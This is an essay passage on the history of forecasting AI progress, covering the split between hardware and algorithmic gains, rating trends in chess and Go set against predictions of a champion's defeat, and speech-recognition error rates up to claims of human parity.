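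With eight times the computing power, the old version of Stockfish gained 189 points. The gap between the old and new versions was 379 points on a list with many different opponents and 631 in Stockfish's games against itself. Hardware therefore explained 50% of the progress by the first measure and 30% by the second, and the author credited algorithms with the rest. The old version needed 32 times the computing power to play as well as the new one, so eight years of programming were equivalent to five doublings of computing power, compared with three from eight years of better hardware.

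Each doubling should add less than the one before, but three doublings closed 189 points of the gap and two more closed at least another 190. The experiment also tested only very fast games, of 30 seconds or less. A roughly even split between hardware and programs seems safe to infer, but not a much more precise one.

### Solvers for planning problems

Mixed integer programming means finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft to put on each route. Companies pay for software that does this quickly, and old versions still run on new computers, so the field has unusually good data. Robert Bixby, who headed the solver company Gurobi, compared versions of the solver CPLEX released between 1991 and 2007 on 1,852 real problems, apparently all on the same hardware. He started with a library of 2,791 problems and removed duplicates, many easy problems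 and a few that were too hard. This test is the main source for Grace's finding that speed doubled every year.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, continued the series with Gurobi's releases. They give the number of problems as 1,892 and found that the software's speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years, which compounds to nearly 700,000-fold, against about 1,500-fold from hardware. They point out that Bixby had a commercial interest in reporting a large speedup. But he also stopped every search after 30,000 seconds and recorded that as the time, which made the early versions look faster than they were and so understated the speedup. Hernandez and Brown knew of no related field with faster measured progress over the period.

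The trend looks smooth over two decades but includes a large jump. According to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), one new version of CPLEX was almost ten times faster than the one before, mainly because its developers had added cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional answers but no whole-number ones. Bixby's chart labels the jump "Mining Theoretical Backlog" because mathematicians had worked out much of the theory long before. Such a backlog eventually runs out, so the jump is weak evidence about later progress.

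*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) multiplies a software speedup of 780,000 by a hardware speedup of 570,000 to get a total speedup of about 450 billion since the early 1990s. Nobody can check this total by experiment, because a problem that took one second in 2015 would have taken about 14,000 years on the old software and hardware. Multiplying the two speedups assumes that new solvers have the same advantage on slow computers as on fast ones, and the SAT results are a reason to doubt that.

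### A census of algorithms

The most quoted example from this field is a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. The mathematician Martin Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and 43,000 to better algorithms. Sherry and Thompson, in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, objected that one striking case is weak evidence about algorithms in general. They went through 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers and listed every problem important enough to be discussed in a textbook. This gave them 128 families of algorithms, each containing different methods for the same problem.

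They compared formulas instead of running the programs. For each family, the formulas show how the number of steps in the worst case grows with the size of the problem, n. The programs in one family find the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, needed about n³ steps. Researchers soon cut this to n², then to n log n, and in 1982 to n. For a list of a million numbers, going from n³ to n reduced the number of steps about a trillionfold in five years. Nobody has improved the formula since.

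| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 17% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 45% |

Nearly half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 13% had improved by more than 1,000% a year. This largely confirms Grace's suspicion that famous examples overstate typical progress. It also shows that, even for one well-defined problem, whether algorithms or hardware improved faster depends on the size of the problem.

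Step formulas leave out constant factors, and some matrix multiplication methods that are fast in theory are useless in practice because their constants are enormous. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed fuller step counts for 62% of the families and found almost the same improvements, so this problem seems to be rare. They included only methods that guarantee an exact answer, which is a more serious limit for AI forecasting because it excludes nearly all of machine learning.

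### The cost of training AlexNet again

Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, applied the same idea to neural networks. They counted the arithmetic operations needed to train later networks to the same accuracy as AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012.

| Network | Year | Reduction in training computation |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3 times |
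| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 21 times |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25 times |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 44 times |

A 44-fold reduction in training arithmetic over seven years means efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Hardware following Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts every two years, would have improved 11-fold in that time. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet, and half as much arithmetic per pass.

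The count is exact, but the measured gain depends on how the networks were trained and which training runs were included. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed the networks' learning rates, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. They counted only the final training run, which leaves out the computation used to search for a good design.

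OpenAI reported faster gains elsewhere, though over short periods. A translation system from 2017 matched a 2014 system with 61 times less training computation, and AlphaZero matched its predecessor from a year earlier at Go with 8 times less. The translation result contrasts with Davis's plateaus, because the computation needed to reach a given score may fall sharply even while a field's scores rise slowly. The method cannot measure new capabilities, which OpenAI thought probably made up the larger part of progress.

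Later estimates suggest faster progress but are very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the computation needed for a fixed ImageNet score halved every 9 months, with a 95% range of 4 to 25 months, which includes the 2020 estimate of 16 months. For language models, it cites a halving time of 8.4 months.

### Gains that grow with computing power

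Hernandez and Brown also estimated that the effective computing power of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018, which is a 300,000-fold increase in actual computing multiplied by the 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018. As with the planning solvers, the estimate holds only if a better algorithm helps equally at every scale.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption on language models. They wanted to explain an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main inventions of those years. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold improvement, but a model with all the inventions was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old design. Even with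 generous allowances for untested inventions, the total stayed below 100-fold.

They then trained models of different sizes and found that one invention helped more as computing increased. This was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The mathematics is short. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error falls as C^(−a) for the old design and C^(−b) for the new one, where C is the computing power used in training and b is larger than a. To match a new model trained with C, the old design needs computing power proportional to C^(b/a), so

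efficiency gain ∝ C^(b/a − 1)

If the exponent b/a − 1 is 0.35, the gain rises about fivefold for every hundredfold increase in computing. The computing used for notable models had been growing 4.1-fold a year, which would raise the gain by 64% a year without any further invention. Gundlach and colleagues report a similar figure, 63% a year, for a series of modern models measured against LSTMs, but the same series has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers.

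When extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, their results imply a total gain of 3,360-fold, most of it from the transformer. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds the idea plausible but objects to extrapolating the LSTM results across more than five orders of magnitude. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) offers some independent support from experiments at two small scales. Some inventions helped at both scales, with a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold, while others made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one.

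Better training data may account for much of what remains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025, much as the SAT experiment tested combinations of solvers and computers. At their largest scale, newer data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and newer designs a 3.7-fold gain. They found that the two contributed almost independently to test scores, but the efficiency gains did not multiply. Both changes together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years, well below the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying 12 by 3.7. These models were small too, so the experiment may have missed gains that appear only with more computing.

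*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a simple formula for an extreme version of this dependence. The usual model is capability = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used in training. The alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

so better algorithms help only while there is enough computing to use them. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000, and raising A to 1,000 changes nothing. When T later reaches 1,000 as well, capability jumps to 1 million. A forecaster who used the usual model would divide capability by computing power and conclude that algorithms had become ten times better that year, although nobody had invented anything.

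## Chess and Go ratings and the forecasts of a champion's defeat

A forecaster who expects hardware and programming to keep improving doesn't need to know how much each contributes, and can extrapolate the best programs' ratings to the world champion's. Competition records made this possible for chess from the 1960s and for Go from about 1990. Machines have since beaten the champions of both games, so the forecasts can be checked for accuracy.

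### How the chess series were compiled

Early programs seldom played rated people, so their ratings on the human scale are rough. Regan estimates that people and computers played a few hundred games in notable matches under tournament conditions over some forty years, with at most a dozen for any major version of a machine. The US Chess Federation treats a rating based on 25 or fewer games as provisional. If a program scores half the points in twelve games, the 95% range for its rating extends more than 200 points in each direction, or about five years of progress at the rates given below.

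In the late 1970s Ivan Bratko and Daniel Kopec devised a test to rate chess programs without games. They set 24 positions for programs and for human players of known rating, then used the human results to convert each program's score into a rating. Belle's score converted to 2,150, close to the 2,200 that it passed in tournaments in 1983. Regan later rated old games by comparing each move with the choices of a much stronger modern program. For Chess 4.7, the leading program of 1978, this method gives 2,120, plus or minus 490 points. He concludes that the early ratings were basically right, though with margins that wide, quite large errors could go undetected.

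Several people combined such ratings into long series. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, shows computer chess rising from 800 in 1956 to just over 2,700 in 1997. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* reports that its researchers could not find his sources. The 1956 rating must be close to a guess, because by another account no machine could follow all the rules of chess until 1958. L. Stephen Coles plotted a similar series in *Computer Chess*, a 1994 article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's. For later years, Grace used the rating of the top program on the SSDF list at the end of each year. ChessBase has a summary of the period since the first computer tournament in 1970, when the best programs were rated roughly 1,400.

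| Series | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1956–1997 | about 46 points |
| Coles | 1960 to early 1990s | 40 points |
| SSDF year-end leaders | 1985–2007 | 50 points |
| ChessBase's summary | 1970 to the 2020s | about 50 points |

The series overlap and probably share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent measurements would be. Still, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found steady progress apart from the 2008 jump, which was equal to about four years of progress at the usual rate.

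Rating lists for chess programs have adjustments like FIDE's. On the CEGT list, all the top programs dropped about 200 points at the start of 2012. Grace attributes the drop to a change of method, since the programs of 2011 were still available and could not have become weaker.

### Forecasts made from judgement

The best-known forecast, which is older than any of these series, came from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. In 1957 he told a meeting of operations researchers that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, an email to a philosopher who had asked for the source, Simon (1998) confirms the occasion and says that he and Allen Newell published the prediction in 1958.

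He based it on recent achievements and the speed of research. According to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), the achievements included a program that designed small electric motors, one that played a fair game of checkers, and several that knew the rudiments of chess. None of these gave a rate of improvement in chess. Based on Moravec's series, a program would have had to gain about 190 rating points a year to reach championship level by 1967, four times as fast as programs then improved.

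In the 1960s, Coles asked Simon about the prediction. Simon seemed embarrassed but defended it, saying he had assumed more researchers would work on chess and had meant ten years of serious effort. The only condition in the prediction itself concerns the rules of competition. A forecast can reasonably depend on effort, but nobody can score it unless the forecaster says beforehand how much effort it assumes. In a review of old AI forecasts, Open Philanthropy (2016) notes that Simon also expected machines to handle the full range of human problems in a "visible future", which is even harder to score.

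In 1968 John McCarthy, another founder of the field, told the Scottish chess champion David Levy that a program would certainly beat him in ten years. Levy bet that it would not. Coles puts the stake at £500, then worth $1,250, and says that Donald Michie, Seymour Papert and Ed Kozdrowicki joined McCarthy's side. Regan (2017), in *Chess and Informatics*, puts it at $1,000 and names McCarthy and Newell as the men who bet against Levy. Levy won the bet in 1978, when he beat Chess 4.7 by 4.5 points to 1.5. The program won one game, the first that any computer had won against a master.

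McCarthy might have hesitated if he had calculated how fast programs needed to improve. The best program of the late 1960s played like an average tournament player, rated around 1,500, while Levy's international rating was 2,380. Closing that gap in ten years required a gain of 88 points a year. Programs gained 40 to 50 points a year, a rate that would close the gap in 18 to 22 years, between 1986 and 1990. Levy lost all four games of a match against the machine Deep Thought in 1989.

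Judgement could also be too pessimistic about computers. In January 1988 a journalist asked the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he replied, "No way." Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later.

### Forecasts made from trends

Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), the Carnegie Mellon University graduate students who developed Deep Thought, reported in the magazine article *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* that it had a rating of 2,552 and examined 750,000 positions a second. They planned a successor, later called Deep Blue, that would examine about a billion positions a second. They projected a rating of 3,400 for it, about 500 points above Kasparov's record, assuming that the existing relationship between speed and strength would hold. With other planned improvements, they thought it would beat him "perhaps as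 soon as 1992".

This trend related ratings to computing power instead of time. A thousandfold increase in speed allows nearly four extra plies if each takes six times the work. A gain of 800 points therefore means about 200 per ply, the figure that programmers had found for much weaker programs in the 1970s. Coles noted that above master level, which begins at 2,200, an extra ply appeared to add only about 100 points. At that rate, the same machine would reach about 2,950, barely above the team's figure for Kasparov's record.

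The 1992 date failed because the machine was late. Hsu writes in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* that full work on the new chip began only in 1992. The first version arrived in 1995 and the second in 1997. The 1997 Deep Blue also had only 480 chips, according to Hsu (1999) in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, while the 1990 plan had called for 1,000. Even if the team had been right about strength, they would have needed a separate forecast of how long the engineering would take.

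Kasparov accepted that a machine examining a billion positions a second might defeat most grandmasters, and added, "But not Karpov and me!" He expected the best players to prepare for a machine's particular weaknesses. This was a reasonable objection to using ratings, because they average results over many opponents and are a poor guide to a match between two players who have studied each other.

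The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in a 1990 book that a computer would be able to defeat all human players "within the next one or two decades". He later said he had predicted 1998, based on how many moves ahead a champion-level program must look and how fast special-purpose computers were improving. That date was off by one year, but the book's wording allows any date up to 2010, so it is a much easier forecast to satisfy.

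Coles came closest to fitting ratings against time. His line for computers rises 40 points a year, and his line for the best human player rises 2. They cross in 1997 at a rating of about 2,820, "plus or minus some 10 points". That margin is far too narrow. The lines approach each other at 38 points a year, so an error of 100 points in the program's rating moves the date by more than two and a half years. Coles gave Deep Thought II a rating of at least 2,550, while his line would put the best program of 1993 at 2,660. If the computer line starts from 2,550 in that year, the lines cross in 2000.

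He also doubted his own trend line, which had given the correct year, 1997. He knew of IBM's plans for Deep Blue and suggested that the prediction might come true in 1994 instead.

| Forecast | Basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer champion by 1967 | Judgement | 30 years too early |
| McCarthy, 1968: a program can beat Levy by 1978 | Judgement | Levy lost in 1989 |
| Kasparov, January 1988: no grandmaster loses to a computer before 2000 | Judgement | Wrong within ten months |
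| Jim Adams, early 1990: a computer champion within four years | No trend given | About 3 years too early |
| Kurzweil, 1990: within one or two decades | Trend in computer speed | Correct, but a wide range |
| Hsu and colleagues, 1990: perhaps as soon as 1992 | Strength against speed, plus a planned machine | 5 years too early |
| Coles, 1994: 1997 | Ratings against time | Correct |
| Coles, 1994: perhaps 1994 | A planned machine | 3 years too early |

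The forecast by Adams, of the Association for Computing Machinery, appeared in the magazine Compute! (1990). The table gives some support for forecasting from trends rather than judgement, but its forecasts were made at very different distances from the champion's defeat, three years for Coles and forty for Simon. The forecasts people still quote are also the striking ones, and ordinary guesses from 1970 or 1980 have mostly disappeared.

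### A back-test from 1988

A forecaster in 1988 could have calculated the yearly rates of progress that later studies found, though nobody seems to have published them at the time. Chess programs rose from a rating of 1,500 in 1966 to 2,400 in 1988, a gain of 41 points a year. Measured from Moravec's figure of 800 for 1956, the gain was 50 points a year.

The starting point is less clear. In 1988, Berliner's Hitech became the first machine recognised as passing 2,400. Deep Thought was already stronger, but its rating of 2,552 came from games played up to 1990. The target is uncertain too. The highest international rating any player had reached was Bobby Fischer's 2,785. Hsu and colleagues' comparison implies a record of about 2,900 for Kasparov, probably because they used the American scale, which had drifted from the international one. The table counts from late 1988.

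| Program and rating | Champion's rating | At 50 points a year | At 40 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought, 2,552 | 2,785 | 1993 | 1994 |
| Deep Thought, 2,552 | 2,900 | 1995 | 1997 |
| Hitech, 2,400 | 2,785 | 1996 | 1998 |
| Hitech, 2,400 | 2,900 | 1998 | 2001 |

The forecast is therefore 1993 to 2001, with a middle value of about 1997. Most of this eight-year range comes from uncertainty about the ratings at the two ends of the line. The difference between 40 and 50 points a year accounts for only one to three years of it.

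The close match with the actual date overstates the method's accuracy, because hindsight can guide the choice of inputs and the table omits the uncertainty in the ratings. If Deep Thought's true strength was 100 points lower, its forecast dates would be at least two years later. The forecast also assumes that the gains from extra search would not fall sharply above 2,500, although the flattening of Belle's gains had given people some reason to fear this. In 1988, the trend seems to have supported a date in the 1990s or soon after, but not one as early as 1990 or as late as 2020.

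### What Deep Blue's win measured

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997 by 3.5 points to 2.5. They played at tournament speed, which Hsu considered essential because computers do much better against grandmasters in faster games. But six games are weak evidence about ratings. A player rated 100 points below an opponent still expects 2.2 points out of six, and would need only modest luck to score 3.5. An earlier version of Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov in 1996, scoring 2 points out of 6, and over the two matches the machines scored 46% of the points.

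AI Impacts warns that Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov does not show that it had the higher Elo rating. Moravec's chart puts Deep Blue at 2,700 to 2,750, well below the line through its predecessors. Regan's analysis of the moves in the match gives Deep Blue 2,850 and Kasparov 2,585, but with margins of error of 190 and 260 points, the two ranges overlap. According to AI Impacts, the best program on the SSDF list did not pass the highest human rating until 2006. A date later than 1997 is to be expected because SSDF tested programs on ordinary computers, and it is also uncertain how the list's ratings compare with human ratings.

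Simon, McCarthy and Hsu's team forecast that a machine would win a match, which can happen before the machine is the stronger player. Extrapolating a rating trend instead gives the date when the two players are equally strong, at which point each has a roughly even chance of winning a short match. The two dates could differ by up to nine years.

Moravec used Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov to support his method for estimating when computers would equal people at everyday skills. He estimated that Deep Blue had about 3% of the processing power of a human brain, and argued that Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with 3% efficiency. Nobody had measured that efficiency, and Moravec could have called 1% or 10% plausible just as easily, so the match gives his forecast about everyday skills almost no support.

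### A stone a year in Go

In Go, the gap in strength between two players is measured by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start for an even game. Amateur ranks run from high kyu numbers for beginners down to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards, with each grade worth about one stone. Professionals have a separate dan scale with much smaller steps.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates the first Go program to 1968, but there is little good data for the next twenty years. David Fotland, who wrote a leading program, told Grace's readers to distrust early estimates because programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

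The Ing Cup, a computer tournament held until 2000, supplied better evidence. Its winner played teenage trainee professionals of about 6 dan, and the organisers offered larger prizes for winning with smaller handicaps. Grace found that programs improved by a bit under one stone a year, in jumps. The winning handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and at another point did not change for three years. Some of this unevenness arose because the handicaps that earned prizes were two stones apart.

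From the mid-2000s, Go programs regularly played people on the internet server KGS. Zen19, a version of the leading program Zen, rose by close to one dan a year between 2009 and 2013, and records of other programs show a similar pace. Operators could use any hardware they liked and tended to use more for important events, so the rise in ratings reflects both better programs and more powerful computers.

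computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* puts publicised games between people and programs on a single scale. It counts a professional grade as a third of a stone, which makes a 9-dan professional equal to a 9-dan amateur, and a handicap of n stones as worth n − ½. In 1997 the program Handtalk beat two of three 6-dan trainees who each gave it eleven stones. That handicap is worth 10.5 stones, so Handtalk was playing at about 6 kyu.

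By 2013 the best programs on KGS were ranked around 5 or 6 dan, ten or eleven stones stronger than Handtalk had been sixteen years earlier. That is an average gain of about two-thirds of a stone a year, slower than the rate on KGS. A forecaster in 2013 would have estimated that programs were still three or four stones weaker than the top professionals. At one stone a year, programs would catch up in 2016 or 2017, and at two-thirds of a stone a year, between late 2017 and 2019. If the conversion understated the best professionals' strength, each extra stone would add 12 to 18 months to the forecast.

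### AlphaGo and the trend

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional and one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first.

The trend in stones had pointed to a win over a professional earlier than people expected. AlphaGo's developers wrote that people had thought such a win was at least a decade away, and some observers concluded that AlphaGo was ten years ahead of the trend, but the developers were describing expectations. Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional, equal to about 6⅔ dan on the amateur scale. Extending the 2013 level at either rate gives roughly 6½ to 8½ dan by the end of 2015, so a program that kept to the trend could have beaten him. The win over Lee Sedol came at the early edge of the 2016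 to 2019 range, perhaps a year or two ahead of its middle.

Comparing AlphaGo with other programs makes the case for a break much stronger. A version running on a single machine won 99.8% of its games against the leading programs of the time, which is a lead of almost 1,100 points under the Elo formula. The exact figure is unreliable because it depends on very few losses, but an ordinary year of progress does not produce a gap that large. The existing programs had evidently fallen behind the old trend line, and AlphaGo jumped from their level to somewhere on or above it.

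Miles Brundage argued that AlphaGo was not very surprising given the increases in hardware, data and effort. *Performance trends in AI* (Constantin, 2017) reports his argument and agrees that AlphaGo used far more hardware and data than earlier programs. Brundage also plotted how AlphaGo's rating rose with the hardware it ran on. According to computer-go.info, AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui, while programs at an event eleven months earlier had run on laptops with two processor cores. Going from 2 processors to 1,202 is about nine doublings. Go programs had gained 100 points per doubling in the 2008 tests, so this increase would be worth about 900 points at that rate, though those tests also showed the gains shrinking.

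AlphaGo had a very large lead even on a single machine, which limits how much of the lead hardware can explain. Hardware also helps only if a program can use it. According to computer-go.info, faster processors hardly improved Go programs from about 2000 to 2006. A search method introduced in 2006 could spread its work over many processors, and the neural networks that programmers began to try in late 2014 proved very effective. As with the SAT solvers, there may be no correct way to divide the credit between hardware and algorithms.

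Brundage's point about effort is harder to dismiss. Individuals, pairs and university groups had written most of the earlier Go programs, so the trend of one stone a year reflected what they could do. DeepMind worked on the same problem with a large company's budget and staff. A forecaster in 2013 could have allowed for that only by predicting that some company would decide to spend heavily on Go.

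## Speech recognition error rates and how much data they implied

Unlike chess and Go, whose rules stayed fixed, speech recognition covers many tasks, from picking out spoken digits to following a telephone call between friends. A program that recognises digits almost perfectly can fail badly on the telephone call. From the late 1980s the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran public tests in which every team's recogniser transcribed the same recordings. The US defence research agency DARPA sponsored many of these tests.

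### Falling lines on the NIST chart

NIST charted the results. The version in its *Speech to Text* covers 1988 to 2003, with a separate line for each task and a logarithmic error scale from 100% down to 1%. The earliest lines are for people reading sentences aloud, with vocabularies that grow from 1,000 words to 5,000 and then 20,000. Others cover noisy recordings, news broadcasts and telephone conversations. A typical line falls for a few years and ends, and a line for a harder task then starts at a higher error rate.

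One early task used queries to a naval database, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) reports that the best error rate on it fell from about 20% to 3.6% in roughly four years, halving every 19 months. In the 1990s researchers moved on to Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers on set topics. A leading recogniser's first error rate on Switchboard was near 67%, and by 1996 a good one had reached 43%. If the error rate had then kept halving every 19 months, it would have reached 4%, Lippmann's figure for human transcribers, in about 2002, but no recogniser came close until 2016.

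Mitch Weintraub ran an experiment that helps explain the difference. He had people hold conversations and then read the transcripts aloud. His recogniser had an error rate of 52.6% on the conversations and 28.8% on the same words read aloud.

Researchers had good reason to drop a task once it was saturated, meaning that scores were too near the ceiling to separate systems. But this left forecasters with several short series instead of one long one. Error rates fell quickly on each task, but the error rate on whichever task was newest rose from 20% in about 1989 to 67% in 1994.

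### Ten times as many errors as people

The NIST tests ranked recognisers against each other. Lippmann gathered studies in which people had transcribed the same or similar recordings, to find out how far the recognisers were from human performance.

| Material | Human error | Best machine error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of spoken digits (share of strings wrong) | 0.009% | 0.72% | 80 |
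| Spoken letters | 1.6% | 5% | 3 |
| Naval database queries | 0.1% | 3.6% | 36 |
| Newspaper sentences with loud car noise | about 1% | 12.8% | 13 |
| Business news, good microphone | 0.4% | 6.6% | 16 |
| Switchboard conversations | 4% | 43% | 11 |

Machines made more than ten times as many errors as people did in five of the six rows. Some of the human figures are based on little evidence. For example, the 0.1% for naval queries comes from one listener who missed three words out of 2,561.

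Lippmann listed biases that favoured the machines and others that favoured the human listeners. For each task he used the recogniser with the lowest error rate, usually one that its developers had tuned to that task, and no single machine could have matched all these scores. The listeners could often replay a recording, and experimenters corrected their spelling. For the business news he used the majority vote of three listeners, which had an error rate of 0.5% across all microphones. Individual listeners averaged 1.9%, so using the majority vote makes the ratio of machine to human error nearly four times as high.

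### Moore's projection

In 2003 the British speech researcher Roger Moore asked, in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, how much recorded speech a machine would need to close this gap. Recognisers then used hidden Markov models, statistical models that learn from transcribed recordings which sounds tend to follow one another and which words they form. More recordings nearly always reduced errors, and researchers who had once used 50 hours were asking for 5,000.

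Moore took his data from Lamel and colleagues, who had trained a recogniser for broadcast news on growing amounts of speech. Its error rate was 26.4% with 8 hours of training speech, 25.2% with 17, 24.3% with 28, 22.4% with 76 and 21.0% with 140. Plotted against the logarithm of the hours, these results lie almost exactly on a straight line, so each tenfold increase in data removed about the same number of percentage points:

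points per tenfold increase = (26.4 − 21.0) / log10(140 / 8) ≈ 4.34

If the line continues, the error rate reaches zero at

140 × 10^(21.0 / 4.34) ≈ 9.6 million hours

Moore rounded this to 10 million. He did the same with other results from Lamel's group, some of which used human transcripts and others the output of an existing recogniser.

| Study and source of training transcripts | Hours of speech | Error rate | Points per tenfold increase | Hours for zero error |
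|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, recogniser | 8 to 140 | 26.4 to 21.0% | 4.3 | 10 million |
| 2000, recogniser, filtered using captions or transcripts | 6 to 108 | 25.7 to 19.9% | 4.5 | 3 million |
| 2002, recogniser | 27 to 135 | 27.9 to 23.4% | 6.4 | 600,000 |
| 2002, people | 33 to 123 | 20.7 to 18.0% | 4.7 | 800,000 |

The 2002 rows use only the last three results in each series, because lines through those reproduce Moore's figures. The earlier results don't fit those lines. With human transcripts, the error rate fell by 20 points as the amount of speech increased from 12 minutes to one hour, but by less than 3 points from 33 hours to 123. A line through all five results would reach zero at under 3,000 hours. But the curve was still bending and could have kept flattening, in which case reaching zero would take well over 800,000 hours.

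A zero error rate is also a stricter target than human performance, because people make errors too. If the error rate falls 4.34 points with each tenfold increase in data, raising the target by one percentage point divides the required data by about 1.7. A target of 2% would therefore reduce the requirement from 9.6 million hours to 3.3 million.

The assumed shape of the curve matters even more. A curve in which every tenfold increase in data removes 17% of the remaining errors fits all five results in the first row to within a quarter of a percentage point. At 680,000 hours, it gives an error rate of 11%, compared with 5% for the straight line. It reaches 2% at about 10^15 hours.

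Moore compared his projections with the amount of speech that people hear. He estimated about 1,000 hours by the age of two, 10,000 by ten and 150,000 by eighty, and called the adult figures very rough. He projected that a recogniser trained on a ten-year-old's 10,000 hours would still have an error rate of 10 to 20%, and that error-free recognition would require between 4 and 70 human lifetimes of speech. He concluded that collecting more data was not a satisfactory way to reach human performance, and that the field needed methods that changed how quickly errors fell as data increased.

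His projection estimated how much data the methods of 2003 would need but gave no date, so it is harder to score than a forecast of when a machine would win at chess.

### The plateau and the neural networks

Progress on conversational speech seemed to stall during the 2000s. This may partly reflect missing data, because the official tests stopped using telephone conversations. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* last lists them in autumn 2004, and the remaining rounds, up to 2009, used recordings of meetings.

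Moore (2007), in *Spoken Language Processing*, wrote that machines had "a long way to go" before they approached human performance. By 2012 he regarded the plateau as an asymptote, a level that a curve approaches but never crosses. According to Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise*, the researcher Chin-Hui Lee thought machines did so much worse than people when context gave no help because of a basic flaw in the standard approach. The post extended a line from one of Lee's experiments to a 26,000-word vocabulary and got a machine error rate of 90.5%, but warned that this projection was not at all reliable.

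In 2009 SpinVox, a British company that turned voicemail into text, said its system drew on the equivalent of 72 years of audio. That is about 630,000 hours, within the lower of Moore's ranges. The same month, a BBC investigation suggested that call-centre staff had transcribed most of the messages. SpinVox called this incorrect but agreed that people helped with some messages. Its figures came from a company defending its product, so the case is at most a hint that data alone was not enough for the older methods.

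By 2012 the methods had begun to change. Moore's timeline, *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, records that in August 2011 Microsoft reached an error rate of 18.5% on Switchboard with deep neural networks, a 33% improvement over traditional approaches. The older methods must therefore have had an error rate of nearly 28%, about nine points higher. At Moore's slope of 4.34 points per tenfold increase in training speech, the same gain would have taken more than a hundred times as much speech. That slope came from news broadcasts, however, and may not apply to telephone calls.

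Google and IBM announced an error rate of 8% on conversational speech in May 2015. IBM's Picheny (2018) charted Switchboard results and credited earlier gains to better training of hidden Markov models and better adaptation, and the later fall in error rates to deep learning. Moore also changed his mind, and in a January 2015 lecture, *Beyond Siri*, he described speech recognition as "effectively a solved problem" and said the open challenge was to work out why a speaker had said something.

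The asymptote may have been real for hidden Markov models as people then built them. It failed as a forecast for the whole field because it depended on researchers continuing to use those models. Ernest Davis's account of plateaus in machine learning has the same weakness.

### Parity on Switchboard

In January 2016 Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, said that speech recognition would reach parity with people within three years. That was much earlier than the median date of 2030 given by the researchers Moore and Marxer had surveyed in 2015 (*Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, 2023). Microsoft announced parity later in 2016.

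*Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2017) describes the comparison, for which professionals transcribed a set of telephone calls that NIST had used as a test in 2000.

| Recordings | Transcribers | Microsoft's system |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard: strangers discussing a set topic | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| CallHome: friends and relatives talking freely | 11.3% | 11.0% |

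The machine and the transcribers made similar errors and had trouble with the same speakers. People found it very difficult to tell which flawed transcripts came from a human. The team limited its conclusion to cases with enough training data that matched the test.

Lippmann's human error rate was lower, at 4%, though it came from different Switchboard recordings, whose transcripts linguists had checked closely. By that standard, machines had not reached parity in 2016, or even by early 2022, when the lowest published error rate was 4.3%.

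The developers of the 4.3% system also acknowledged that most of the speakers in the test appear in the training data, and that they had tuned the system's settings on the test itself. Both problems would make the error rate lower than the system could achieve with new speakers.

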